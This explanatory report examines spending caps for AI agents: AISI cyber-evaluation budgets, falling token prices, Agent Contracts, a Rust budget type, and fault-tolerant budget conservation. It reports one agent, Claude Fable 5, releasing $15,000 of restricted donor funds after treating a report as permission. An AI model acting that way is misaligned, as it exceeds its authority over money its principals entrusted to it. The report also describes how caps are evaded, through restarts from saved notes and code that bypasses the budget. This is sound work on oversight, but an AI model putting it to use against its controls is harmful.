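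Three models scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible, finite budget makes a model settle on an answer, whereas a model with no limit keeps exploring after it has found its best one. The comparison can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of displaying the remaining balance, since an unlimited run has no balance to display.

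### Simulated cyber tasks and other tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models perform simulated cyberattacks, partly to judge how dangerous they could be. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

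AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

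Larger budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budgets on five other benchmarks above their usual levels. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics and on expert-level questions, although the gains differed widely between models. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on medical conversations and one set of software faults. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

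Even within security work, attackers and defenders may benefit differently from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished runs and counted what each agent would have achieved with a cap of $0.80. Success rose with spending on offensive tasks, but extra spending helped little on defensive tasks, which involved investigating logs. There, the agent often kept making queries after it had missed the crucial detail. Replaying a run can't show how an agent would have behaved if it had known about the cap, but the result suggests that a tight cap would reduce success less for defenders than for attackers.

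AISI's high-budget attack runs, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. The $200 a day that Apple allows some engineers would pay for about twenty runs at that average cost. A cap high enough for ordinary work therefore still allows most of what AISI measured.

### Why a dollar cap loosens over time

If tokens get cheaper, the same dollar cap buys more of them. Suppose input and output tokens together average $5 per million, so a $10 cap buys 2 million. If the price halves every year, $10 buys 16 million tokens after three years. To keep the agent at 2 million tokens, the operator would by then have to lower the cap to $1.25.

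Giving an agent eight times the tokens won't make it eight times as successful. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, eight times the tokens, or three doublings, would take the same model from 5% to about 21%.

How fast prices fall depends on which price one measures. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked the price of a token within each class of model. Epoch AI tracked the price of tokens from models that reached a fixed benchmark score, using data it dates from April 2023 to March 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, cite a third measure, the cost of getting one correct answer, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails.

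| What the estimate measures | Source | How many times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token price, cheapest models | Du | 1.9 |
| Token price, mid-range models | Du | 1.6 |
| Token price at a fixed benchmark score | Epoch AI | 9 to 900 |
| One correct answer, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Cited in *The Price of Progress* | 3.2 |
| One correct answer, MATH 500 (mathematics problems) | Cited in *The Price of Progress* | 24.5 |

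If token prices fell at the rates Du found, a $10 cap would buy 6.6 times as many tokens from the cheapest models after three years, and 3.8 times as many from mid-range ones. Du found no clear fall in flagship prices, because flagship models that reason before answering cost far more. Estimates based on the price of reaching a fixed score show much faster falls because they also count model improvements, which can let a cheap new model match an expensive old one. Epoch warns that the fastest falls may not continue.

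The estimates in the table come from different tests and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Token prices can fall much faster than the cost of a finished task. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new model uses three times as many, the task becomes only about 3.3 times cheaper. To estimate what a dollar cap permits, an operator should use the cost per finished task, which AISI calculates by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

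Switching models can make the same cap cover far more work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, released five months later. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at advertised prices. A $10 cap would cover 35 average tasks with DeepSeek but not even one with Opus. On the longest exercise, however, DeepSeek completed fewer steps than an older, weaker Claude model.

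Falling prices don't affect a token cap, but the same cap still allows more over time because newer models do more with each token. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI gave seven models the same budget of 10 million tokens for a simulated 32-step attack. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

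### Whether limiting spending limits harm

The best argument for caps as a safety measure is that many kinds of harm take sustained effort, and a cap limits how long an agent can keep searching for a way to succeed. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week. AISI's longest Opus runs cost $0.85 per million tokens. At that rate, one billion tokens would cost $850, so a $10 cap would end such an operation very early.

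A cap also limits retries. If each attempt costs $2 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, $10 pays for five attempts and a 41% chance of at least one success. An agent with no cap could keep trying until it succeeded. A cap limits scale too. If a fraudulent message costs a cent to write, $10 buys a thousand messages and $10,000 buys a million. When an agent stops at its cap, its operator also has a chance to notice what it has been doing.

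The protection a spending cap provides weakens as prices fall, and it depends on the cap covering restarts. An agent that saves notes to a file can pick up in its next run where the last one stopped, so ten runs capped at $10 each may achieve much of what one $100 run would.

The main objection is that some harmful acts need almost no effort. An agent with access to a company's customer database could delete it with one short command. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, reading 100,000 tokens of cached history and writing a 400-token request costs six cents, and no useful cap is that low. The cost depends on how much the model reads and writes, which has little to do with the consequences of what it writes. Purchase limits have a similar weakness, since the unwanted running shoes cost well under the buyer's limit.

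In Benchek and colleagues' simulated companies, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that should have stayed restricted. Keeping the money restricted would have taken about as many tokens. A lower budget could have prevented the mistake only by stopping the agent before it reached a decision, which would also have left the accounts unfinished.

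To prevent harm from a single action, such as deleting a database, the operator has to withhold permission for that action or require a person's approval. A spending cap can help against harm that requires long searches or many actions, if the operator bases the cap on tests. For example, if an agent fails at a dangerous task with 50 million tokens, a cap of 10 million in daily use leaves some margin. The operator would have to repeat the test for every new model and count all the agent's runs towards the cap.

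## Agent Contracts and a budget checked by the compiler

Testing an agent at several budgets shows only what it did in those tests. A proof that spending stays under a cap would also cover untested runs, including ones where an attacker manipulates the agent. Two papers from 2026 come close to such a proof. In January, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) expressed an agent's limits as a formal contract that software enforces while the agent runs. In June, Khan published his catalogue of overruns together with a budget that a compiler keeps from being copied or reused.

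### What a proof about spending needs

A general form for such proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone can't give high confidence in an AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

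- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

A spending cap fits this form well. Let Sₜ be the total spent after t model calls and B the limit. The specification is

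Sₜ ≤ B for every t, with probability 1

A budget is one of the easier kinds of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want. They put hand-written rules for narrow properties at level 3. One of their examples, a system that manages a data centre, includes caps on computing power.

The world model has to describe how money leaves the account. For a cap with reservations, it is enough to specify that every charge comes from a call that passed the check and that no call costs more than the amount reserved for it.

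For the proof, let L be the cost of all finished calls plus the reservations for calls still running. L starts at zero. The software starts a new call only if L plus the new reservation is at most B, so starting a call can't push L above B. When a call finishes, its actual cost replaces its reservation and is no larger, so L can't rise. L therefore never exceeds B, and actual spending never exceeds L.

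This proof doesn't depend on what the language model does, so it also covers an agent that is confused or follows an attacker's instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues intend this, since their approach makes no assumption about how developers built the AI system. They also accept runtime checks, so a hard cap qualifies.

The difficult part is the world model, because the provider decides what each call costs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one call in 1,000 costs more than its reservation, this lower bound is 96% for a task of 40 calls and 37% for one of 1,000 calls. In practice the cap would hold more often, because a call that costs too much breaks it only when little budget remains.

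### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan define a contract as seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The table applies this definition to an agent that reviews proposed code changes. The input, output and resource limits come from their examples, and the rest are invented.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input (I) | What the agent receives | The name of a code repository and the number of a proposed change |
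| Output (O) | The format and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict, with at least 80% of the problems found |
| Skills (S) | The tools and knowledge the agent may use | Reading files and running tests, but not making payments |
| Resources (R) | A separate budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, $5 |
| Time (T) | A start time and a duration | One hour from the start |
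| Success criteria (Φ) | Conditions with weights, and a pass mark | All files read (0.6), tests run (0.4), pass mark 0.9 |
| Termination conditions (Ψ) | Events that end the contract whether or not the work is finished | A budget used up, time over, cancellation, a fatal error |

A contract starts as a draft, becomes active and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The rules conflict when an agent uses exactly its budget, because it may use the full amount but its contract counts as violated once its use reaches that amount. An agent that delivers an acceptable review after using all of its 100,000-token budget has both kept to its limit and violated its contract. A developer implementing the definition has to choose between the two rules.

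The contract is the specification, and software checks that the agent follows it while the agent runs. Ye and Tan don't prove that the software always keeps spending under the limit, and they leave formal verification of contracts to later work.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent with a contract can issue smaller contracts to sub-agents. Budget conservation requires that the sub-agents' budgets never total more than the budget they came from. Ye and Tan apply this rule to each resource separately, so a surplus of tokens can't make up for a shortage of dollars.

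They suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the total for coordination and unexpected costs. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, a main agent has 90,000 to share among other agents. If it expects research, analysis and writing to need effort in the ratio 3:2:1, it allocates them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the research agent finishes after 25,000 tokens, its unused 20,000 join the reserve in a shared pool of 30,000.

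The conservation rule limits total spending only if each sub-agent stays within its own share. Suppose the research agent uses 60,000 tokens instead of 45,000 because its last call was very long. If the other two use their full shares, the total comes to 105,000 tokens, which exceeds the overall budget even though the sub-agents' budgets added up correctly.

The guarantee also weakens if a proof relies on average costs. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) has a conservation theorem for agents that write code. Its software checks how the budget is divided when it builds the system and rejects allocations that are too large. When the cost of each step varies at random and only its average is known, the theorem guarantees only that average spending stays within the budget.

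To limit the chance of a large overrun, the software must also cap each call. With at most 50 steps of at most 6,000 tokens each, the paper's formula puts the probability of going t tokens above the average at no more than exp(−2t² / (50 × 6,000²)). For an agent that averages 100,000 tokens, the chance of using more than 200,000 is at most 1.5 in 100,000, but the bound for using more than 110,000 is 89%. Multiplying the two caps gives a hard maximum of 300,000 tokens, three times the average.

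### Soft limits, hard limits and one expensive call

Ye and Tan combine an advisory budget with a hard cap, which they call soft and hard enforcement. They cite evidence that models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight. A monitor enforces the hard cap by adding up consumption after each action and stopping the agent when the total exceeds a limit.

Ye and Tan acknowledge that the monitor can't prevent one expensive call from exceeding the budget, because it learns how many tokens a call used only when the call ends. They still describe enforcement over several calls as "full", which can only mean that no further call starts after the total passes the limit. Time limits have the same gap, because the monitor checks the clock before each action, not during it.

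They want model providers to let software cancel a response partway through and to guarantee reservations. But reserving the worst-case cost of each call in advance would be a simpler way to solve much of the problem, and their own software can do this. When Khan tested it with a $0.02 cap, it allowed one call and refused the next before it started.

### Where the savings came from

Ye and Tan report that contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525 in a test on 70 programming problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. One agent wrote a solution and another ran it against test cases, then approved it or asked for changes. The agents worked on each problem once with a contract and once without.

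| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Most rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Budget shown to the agents | Yes | No |
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Standard deviation | about 3,200 | about 72,700 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 37 | 42 |

The 50,000-token limit probably contributed little to the saving. The average run with a contract used 7% of it, so few runs can have come near it. The limit of three rounds and the messages about the budget must account for most of the saving, but the test changed all three at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also can't show how much a contract saves compared with having no limits, because the agents without contracts had to stop after six rounds.

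Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so 525 times lower variance means a standard deviation about 23 times smaller. Without a contract, the standard deviation was twice the average, which suggests that a few very long runs used most of the tokens. Avoiding such runs helps an operator who has to set a budget in advance, even if the typical run uses just as many tokens.

The contract may also have reduced accuracy. The agents solved five fewer problems with it, a drop of 7.1 percentage points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With only 70 problems, however, a real drop of around 15 points would also fit the data. Even after accounting for the lost solutions, the agents used far fewer tokens with a contract, about 6,500 per solved problem compared with 57,700 without one.

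A second test measured conservation, meaning whether the budgets handed out added up to no more than the total. Three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics under a shared limit of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan found no violations, but software can guarantee this by arithmetic when it divides up the total. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, an overrun of 40%. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, and the monitor did end the run, but only well after the agent had passed its cap.

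The reported rise in success from 70% to 86% comes from a test that compared three contracts, with different reasoning settings and time limits, on 50 logic puzzles.

| Mode | Reasoning | Time limit | Runs that timed out | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 13 | 35 |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 7 | 38 |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 5 | 43 |

The balanced mode solved eight more puzzles than the urgent one and had eight fewer timeouts. If a timeout counted as a failure, the urgent mode was right on 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished and the balanced mode on 43 of 45, which is almost the same rate. The gain therefore seems to come more from the longer time limit than from better answers. The modes had the same token budgets, so the test provides little evidence about spending caps.

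### A budget that the program can use only once

A monitor works only if every part of the program uses it correctly. In most programming languages a budget is an ordinary number that any part of the program can copy. If a main agent with $10 passes that number to two sub-agents, each may spend $10.

Khan prevents this with an affine type, a type whose values a program can use at most once. He wrote his budget in Rust. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a program a computer can run, tracks which part of the program owns each value and can reject code that breaks the language's rules. When one part of the program hands a budget to another, it no longer has that budget.

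For example, a program with a $10 budget might be about to make a call that costs at most $0.70. The program passes the budget to an operation called `spend`, which uses up the $10 budget and returns a new one of $9.30, along with a receipt for the reserved $0.70. If the call costs only $0.51, the program can use the receipt to recover the other $0.19.

The compiler now rejects three mistakes. If later code tries to spend the original $10 again, the compiler reports that the value has moved. If code tries to copy a budget, the compiler reports that no copy operation exists. The third mistake is spending a budget after dividing it with `split`, an operation that uses up the budget and returns two smaller ones, which the program can give to two sub-agents. For example, if the main agent splits $9.30 into $5 and $4.30, it can't also spend the original $9.30.

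Linear values are stricter and must be used exactly once. Move, a language for digital assets, enforces this rule so that a program can't accidentally lose a coin. Khan chose the looser rule because losing a permission to spend can't push spending over the cap. If a sub-agent crashes while holding $5, the program can no longer spend that $5, so it spends less than it could have.

### What the compiler doesn't check

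The compiler tracks who owns a budget, but not what a model call costs. The running program enforces the cap by subtracting from the budget when it reserves money for a call. The compiler only stops programmers from bypassing that subtraction by copying or reusing a budget, and Khan states that it adds no stronger limit on cost.

Code that has permission to create budgets can also get around the limit by creating a new budget whenever the old one runs out, so Khan restricts that permission to a short list of files that an operator can review. A programmer could also call the provider without using the budget. Rust programs typically include more than a hundred packages by other people, and some of these may contain code that bypasses the compiler's checks. The guarantee applies to the code that programmers write, and Khan estimates that proving it for the compiled program would take one person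 about twelve months.

The subtraction also depends on the earlier conditions for cost estimates, billing reports, prices and reply length. These conditions correspond to the world model in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Khan measured the margin in some of these conditions.

His estimator for Anthropic's models counts the bytes in a request and doubles the result, because the byte count alone was too low by a factor of 1.88 in the worst case he observed, a request with complicated tool descriptions. Doubling therefore leaves a margin of about 6%. A request with more complicated descriptions, or a change in how Anthropic divides text into tokens, could exceed it.

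He simulated a provider that reports only part of what it charges, to see what dishonest or faulty billing reports would do. Each row covers 1,000 sessions with a $0.02 cap.

| Real charge as a multiple of the reported charge | Sessions over the cap | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 666 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 354.4% |

The program can't detect the error, because it receives only the reported charges. Refunds cause the overshoot, because an understated cost returns too much of the reservation to the budget. Khan points out that an operator who doesn't trust the reports can turn refunds off and treat every reservation as spent, though this uses up the budget much sooner.

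Comparing the program's total with the provider's actual bill also reduces overshoot. When the simulation corrected the total after every three calls, the average overshoot at a factor of five fell from 138% to 23%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same kind of safeguard for AI systems in general, with software that watches for signs that the world model is wrong and switches the system off or hands over to a backup if it finds any.

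A limit on output tokens may not cover hidden reasoning. According to Khan, models that reason before answering can produce 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones. Suppose a program reserves $0.0075 for a 500-token answer, at $15 per million output tokens. If the model also writes 10,000 hidden tokens that the limit doesn't cover, the reply costs about $0.16, or 21 times the reservation.

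A separate limit on reasoning tokens fixes this where a provider offers one. A limit of 1,024 tokens at the same price adds about $0.015 to the reservation. Khan excludes Anthropic's reasoning models, but the assumption may also hold for them because their thinking counts towards max_tokens.

### Careful Python did as well

To test the compiler, Khan first wrote nine short programs that each misused a budget. The compiler rejected all nine.

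He then compared the careless Python code from the earlier test, in which three agents overspent a shared cap in all 30 trials, with four careful versions. He counts only three in his summary. Two used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and change the balance, and two gave each agent its own share of the budget. Every call needed a reservation of $0.00031.

| Version | Budget | Trials over budget | Agents allowed to run | Average spending |
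|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | $0.0006 | 30 of 30 | 3 | $0.00069 |
| Python, lock and reservations | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 1 | $0.00023 |
| Rust, lock and reservations | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 1 | $0.00001 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 0 | $0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0010 | 0 of 30 | 3 | $0.00069 |

The Rust version with a lock spent less than the Python one because its prompt was much shorter. The split version with the smaller budget stayed under its cap by refusing every call, since each agent's share was $0.0002 and a call needed $0.00031. Splitting a small budget can leave every agent with too little to make a call, even when the total would pay for one of them.

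These results show that a programmer who writes the lock correctly gets the same protection in Python. Affine types help when the programmer forgets to write it. Khan translated the careless version into Rust in three different ways, and the compiler rejected each one. The 30 repetitions add little evidence, however, because he had set the model to give nearly the same answer every time.

With a single agent, the type made no difference. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 trials. In the same paper, five existing tools went over a $0.02 cap in every trial, while the Rust budget never did. The counter's results show that the Rust budget stayed within the cap when the five tools did not because it reserved money before each call, which software in any language can do.

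In a more varied set of 160 runs, on two models at several levels of randomness, none exceeded the cap. All of this evidence comes from tasks in which an agent retries a failing step. Khan didn't test agents that search large document collections or work with images, where costs may be harder to estimate.

Few developers can use the compiler's protection today, because none of the 21 projects in his catalogue is written in Rust. His Python version can check for reuse only while the program runs.

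### What caution costs

The default estimator reserves 6.2 times the actual cost on average, but the median is 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates raise the average. A version that adjusts its estimates based on earlier calls lowers the median to 2.1.

Khan connected his budget to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave it 40 small tasks and a $0.05 cap. The software completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price of $0.0018. But the software reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost, just over a cent per task, so the next reservation exceeded the remaining budget.

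In this case, cautious reservations left 19% of the budget unspent. With a $5 cap and the same tasks, the software would still leave about a cent unspent, or 0.2%. The unspent amount depends on the size of one reservation, so it matters most for small budgets and for agents that make many calls at once. If 25 sub-agents each ran one of these tasks at once, the program would have to reserve $0.26 for about $0.05 of work.

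The refused tasks were legitimate, and an operator might prefer a small overshoot to losing them. A company that pays a monthly invoice loses nothing by reserving too much, as long as its budget is large. A company with a tight prepaid balance may do better with exact token counts, even though they delay each call.

### Programs whose cost is known in advance

Software that charges for computing can avoid most of these estimates by setting its own prices. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts, measures their work in units called gas. Each instruction uses a set amount of gas, and adding two numbers uses 3 units. Whoever starts a program sets a gas limit, and the network deducts the gas for each instruction before running it. With 100 units left, a program can perform 33 additions, and the network stops it before the 34th.

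The operator can't divide a single model call in this way and learns its price only after the provider has counted the tokens. Khan identifies this as the main difference. Gas prices are part of the system that runs the program, whereas an outside company sets the price of a model call and counts the tokens. The provider could charge as Ethereum does, because it generates a reply one token at a time and knows the price of each. A maximum response length is already a crude version of this, since the provider stops the reply at a fixed number of tokens.

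Ethereum also undoes a program's changes when the gas runs out, although it keeps the fee. An agent that runs out of budget may already have sent emails or edited files, and stopping it doesn't undo those actions.

Fixed prices also let software calculate a limit before a program runs, through static analysis of its code. If a loop performs 50 units of work on every item in a list, an analyser can conclude that a list of n items takes 50n units plus a constant. Khan cites GASTAP, which calculates such upper bounds for smart contracts, and RAML, which does so for ordinary programs.

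An analyser can determine much less about an agent's main loop, because the code doesn't specify when the model will stop requesting tools. If the developer adds a limit of 40 calls and a maximum cost of $0.80 per call, the analyser can multiply them and report that a run will cost at most $32. That figure is of little use for planning if a typical run costs $2, but the analysis would reveal a missing limit before anyone starts the agent.

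*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an analysis that finds missing limits by tracing the paths in an agent's code along which the result of one step can trigger another, then checking that an effective limit covers each path. Missing limits were behind many of the overruns in the catalogue, but the analysis doesn't show whether an existing limit is low enough. At $0.80 a call, a loop limited to 10,000 calls could still cost $8,000.

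## Keeping one budget intact across many agents and failing networks

Khan's budget type protects a budget inside a single program, but agents that share a job often run on several computers, where messages get lost and machines crash. Budget conservation as Ye and Tan define it doesn't cover these failures, because they happen after the main agent has divided the budget.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with a small example in which a main agent may make two payments and delegates one to each of two sub-agents, A and B.

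1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software waits, concludes that A has crashed and refunds A's unit.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through late.

The agents have now made three payments with permission for two, although the sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than two.

A longer timeout makes this rarer but can't rule it out. However long the software waits without a reply, it can't tell whether the payment failed or went through and the reply is late. A refund is correct if the payment failed, but lets the agents overspend if it went through. A shopping agent that gets no reply to its $195 payment for a jacket faces the same uncertainty.

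### Holding the money until the outcome is known

Zhu and Wang represent a budget as credits, each with exactly one owner. When an agent hands a credit to a sub-agent, the software removes it from the sender's balance before sending it, and neither agent can spend it until the sub-agent's side accepts it. Like Khan's Rust budget, a credit can be moved but not copied. But databases record who owns each credit, so the record survives a crash and covers several programs.

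Exclusive ownership also matters when several agents report to one. If a research agent and an analysis agent each report the same $50 to a writing agent, the writing agent could add the balances and count $100. The software therefore merges credits only if they don't overlap, and it cancels the originals when it creates the merged one.

A payment then goes through these steps:

1. The software reserves the most that the payment could cost and saves the reservation in its database, together with an identifier for the payment.
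2. Before sending anything, it moves the reservation into quarantine and saves that change too.
3. It sends the payment through a gateway, which checks the request and records that it has accepted it.
4. If a signed receipt comes back, the software records the actual charge as spent and releases the rest. With $200 reserved and a charge of $195, $5 returns to the budget.
5. If no reply comes back, the money stays in quarantine, and the software uses the same identifier to ask the gateway what happened.

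If the software crashes after saving the reservation but before quarantining the money, it can tell from its records that it never sent the payment, so it can release the money when it restarts. If it crashes just after quarantining the money, it can't tell whether the payment went out, and the money may sit idle although nobody has been paid. Zhu and Wang accept this drawback because sending the payment before quarantining the money could leave a payment with no record that it happened.

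The software releases quarantined money only with proof that the payment did not happen and never will. Every credit has a version number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch. When an agent goes missing, the software raises the number, and the gateway then refuses new requests with the old one. This stops an agent that resumes later from using its old credit, but it doesn't cancel a payment the gateway had already accepted, so the gateway must also certify that it never accepted the request in question. If it can't, an administrator can write the money off, and the software will never make it spendable again, whatever evidence arrives later.

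### The two conservation equations

The first equation, ledger conservation, accounts for every unit of the budget:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

- **Available** credit belongs to an agent that can spend it.
- Credit **in transit** is on its way from one agent to another.
- **Reserved** credit backs a payment that the software has not yet cleared for sending.
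- **Quarantined** credit backs a payment that may have gone out and whose outcome is unknown.
- **Committed** credit has paid for something, as a receipt confirms.
- **Forfeited** credit is money that an administrator has written off.
- The **issued** amount is the original budget.

In the example with two payments, the units move as follows, with none in transit or forfeited at the end of any step.

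| Step | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each hold one unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A's payment goes out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The reply gets lost and the timeout passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A's receipt arrives late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The timeout changes nothing in the table. If B asks for another payment at that point, the software refuses because no unit is available.

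The second equation, effect conservation, connects the ledger to what happened outside it:

for every ι in Obs there is exactly one o with Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Obs is the gateway's list of payments and other actions that have taken place, and ι is one of them. An operation, o, is one attempt to act for which the software reserved credit. Covered(ι, o) means that the credit behind o is still in quarantine, forfeited, or committed for the amount on ι's receipt. B is the issued budget. Exposure is the actual cost of all settled payments plus the highest possible cost of all unresolved ones. If an agent with a $500 budget has settled one payment of $195 and has another of up to $200 unresolved, its exposure is $395 and it can spend at most $105 more.

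The ledger can balance while real spending exceeds the budget. If a gateway carried out one reserved payment twice, the ledger would still record only one. If a receipt listed a charge of zero for a payment that cost $50, the ledger would return $50 to the budget even though the agent had already spent it. The second equation rules out both cases, but only if the gateway behaves as the proof assumes.

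### Why two sides of a network split can't share a unit

A broken connection between two offices creates a problem even when no payment is in doubt. Suppose $100 remains that belongs to neither office, and the New York and London offices both know about it when the connection fails. Zhu and Wang prove that the $100 can't remain spendable in both places without a risk of spending it twice. The proof compares three situations:

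- Only New York gets a request for $100. If the money is to stay spendable there, New York has to approve it.
- Only London gets such a request, and has to approve it for the same reason.
- Both offices get a request. New York has exactly the information it had in the first situation, and London has what it had in the second, so both approve and spend $200.

Better software can't avoid this, because neither office can tell the third situation from the other two. Random choices don't help either, because if each office sometimes approves when it alone gets a request, both will sometimes approve at once.

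An operator therefore has to choose what to give up:

| Design | What happens during a split | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One central counter | Offices that can't reach it stop spending | Work halts although money remains |
| A copy of the total in each office | Every office keeps spending | Two offices can spend twice the budget |
| A separate share for each office | Each office spends up to its share | Money sits idle in one office while another runs out |

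Microsoft's early version of TokenOps made the mistake in the middle row when two programs each kept their own total for a $2 cap.

Dividing the budget in advance is safe but wasteful. The shares can be too small for any single purchase, as when Khan split his Rust budget three ways, and agents without work tie up money. If ten agents each get $100 and eight have nothing to do, $800 goes unused. The software can move credit from idle agents to busy ones, but only while the agents can communicate. Zhu and Wang suggest giving each agent a share based on its expected needs and moving credit before a planned disconnection.

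For model calls that cost a few cents, a company may reasonably prefer going slightly over budget to having its agents stop working. Refusing a large payment that can't be reversed usually costs less than making it twice.

### Escrow and the bounded counter

Database researchers worked out how to divide a limit in advance, a method they call escrow, long before anyone built language-model agents. Zhu and Wang say they did not invent escrow. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) used it to build a "bounded counter" for databases that keep copies in several parts of the world.

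Balegas and colleagues give the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. They treat the 30 that users may subtract as 30 rights to subtract one. Three data centres can hold ten rights each and use them without contacting the others. Each data centre's records always include the rights it has used or given away, but may not yet include rights that another has sent it. Its count of the rights it holds can therefore be too low but never too high.

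A data centre that runs short of rights requests half the difference from one that has more. For example, a data centre with 2 rights requests 4 from one with 10, leaving both with 6. During a network split, each side can keep using its own rights but can't get more from the other side.

Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter with servers on the American east and west coasts and in Europe. They started it at 6,000 and had client programs subtract from it until nothing was left. The bounded counter never went past the limit, while an ordinary counter, where a client reads the value and then subtracts, overshot it, and by more when there were more clients.

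The bounded counter was also quick. With a single central copy on the east coast, clients in the other two regions waited 80 to 96 milliseconds for a round trip. Of two bounded-counter designs, the one that handled heavy traffic better added only about 2 milliseconds to the time an ordinary local counter took. A few operations took much longer because a data centre had to fetch rights from another, which happened more often as the counter approached its limit.

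Later researchers applied the idea to money. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses a health system's budget as its example, with purchases of supplies subtracted from it. *Stingray* (2025) uses bounded counters for account balances on a blockchain, so that the network doesn't have to agree on the order of every payment.

Spending from a bounded counter subtracts from a number in the database, and the database records whether the subtraction happened. But an agent's payment takes place at another company, so the counter can be correct even when the agent pays twice. Zhu and Wang add quarantine, receipts and the gateway to handle this case.

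### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang proved by hand, using induction, that both equations hold when the issuer creates the budget and that every permitted step preserves them. The equations therefore also hold whenever a machine crashes or a connection fails. The proof does not cover whether the work gets finished, and an agent that has lost its connection and used up its share may have to refuse requests forever.

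The proof depends on nine assumptions, and these five would probably be the hardest to meet in practice:

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the gateway | An agent with its own card number spends outside the budget |
| No payment costs more than its reservation | Real spending exceeds the budget while the ledger still balances |
| The gateway recognises a repeated request | A retry pays twice |
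| Receipts are genuine and never contradict each other | A false report of failure releases money that the agent has already spent |
| Databases keep saved records after a crash | The software forgets a reservation and spends the money again |

The first assumption is complete coverage, in the sense used earlier. Several others depend on the company that receives the request, and Zhu and Wang distinguish three levels of cooperation from it. If a service recognises repeated requests, refuses outdated ones and can report what happened, both equations can hold. If it only issues receipts, the software can still avoid unsafe refunds, but money may stay in quarantine permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger balances but can't be used to verify real costs.

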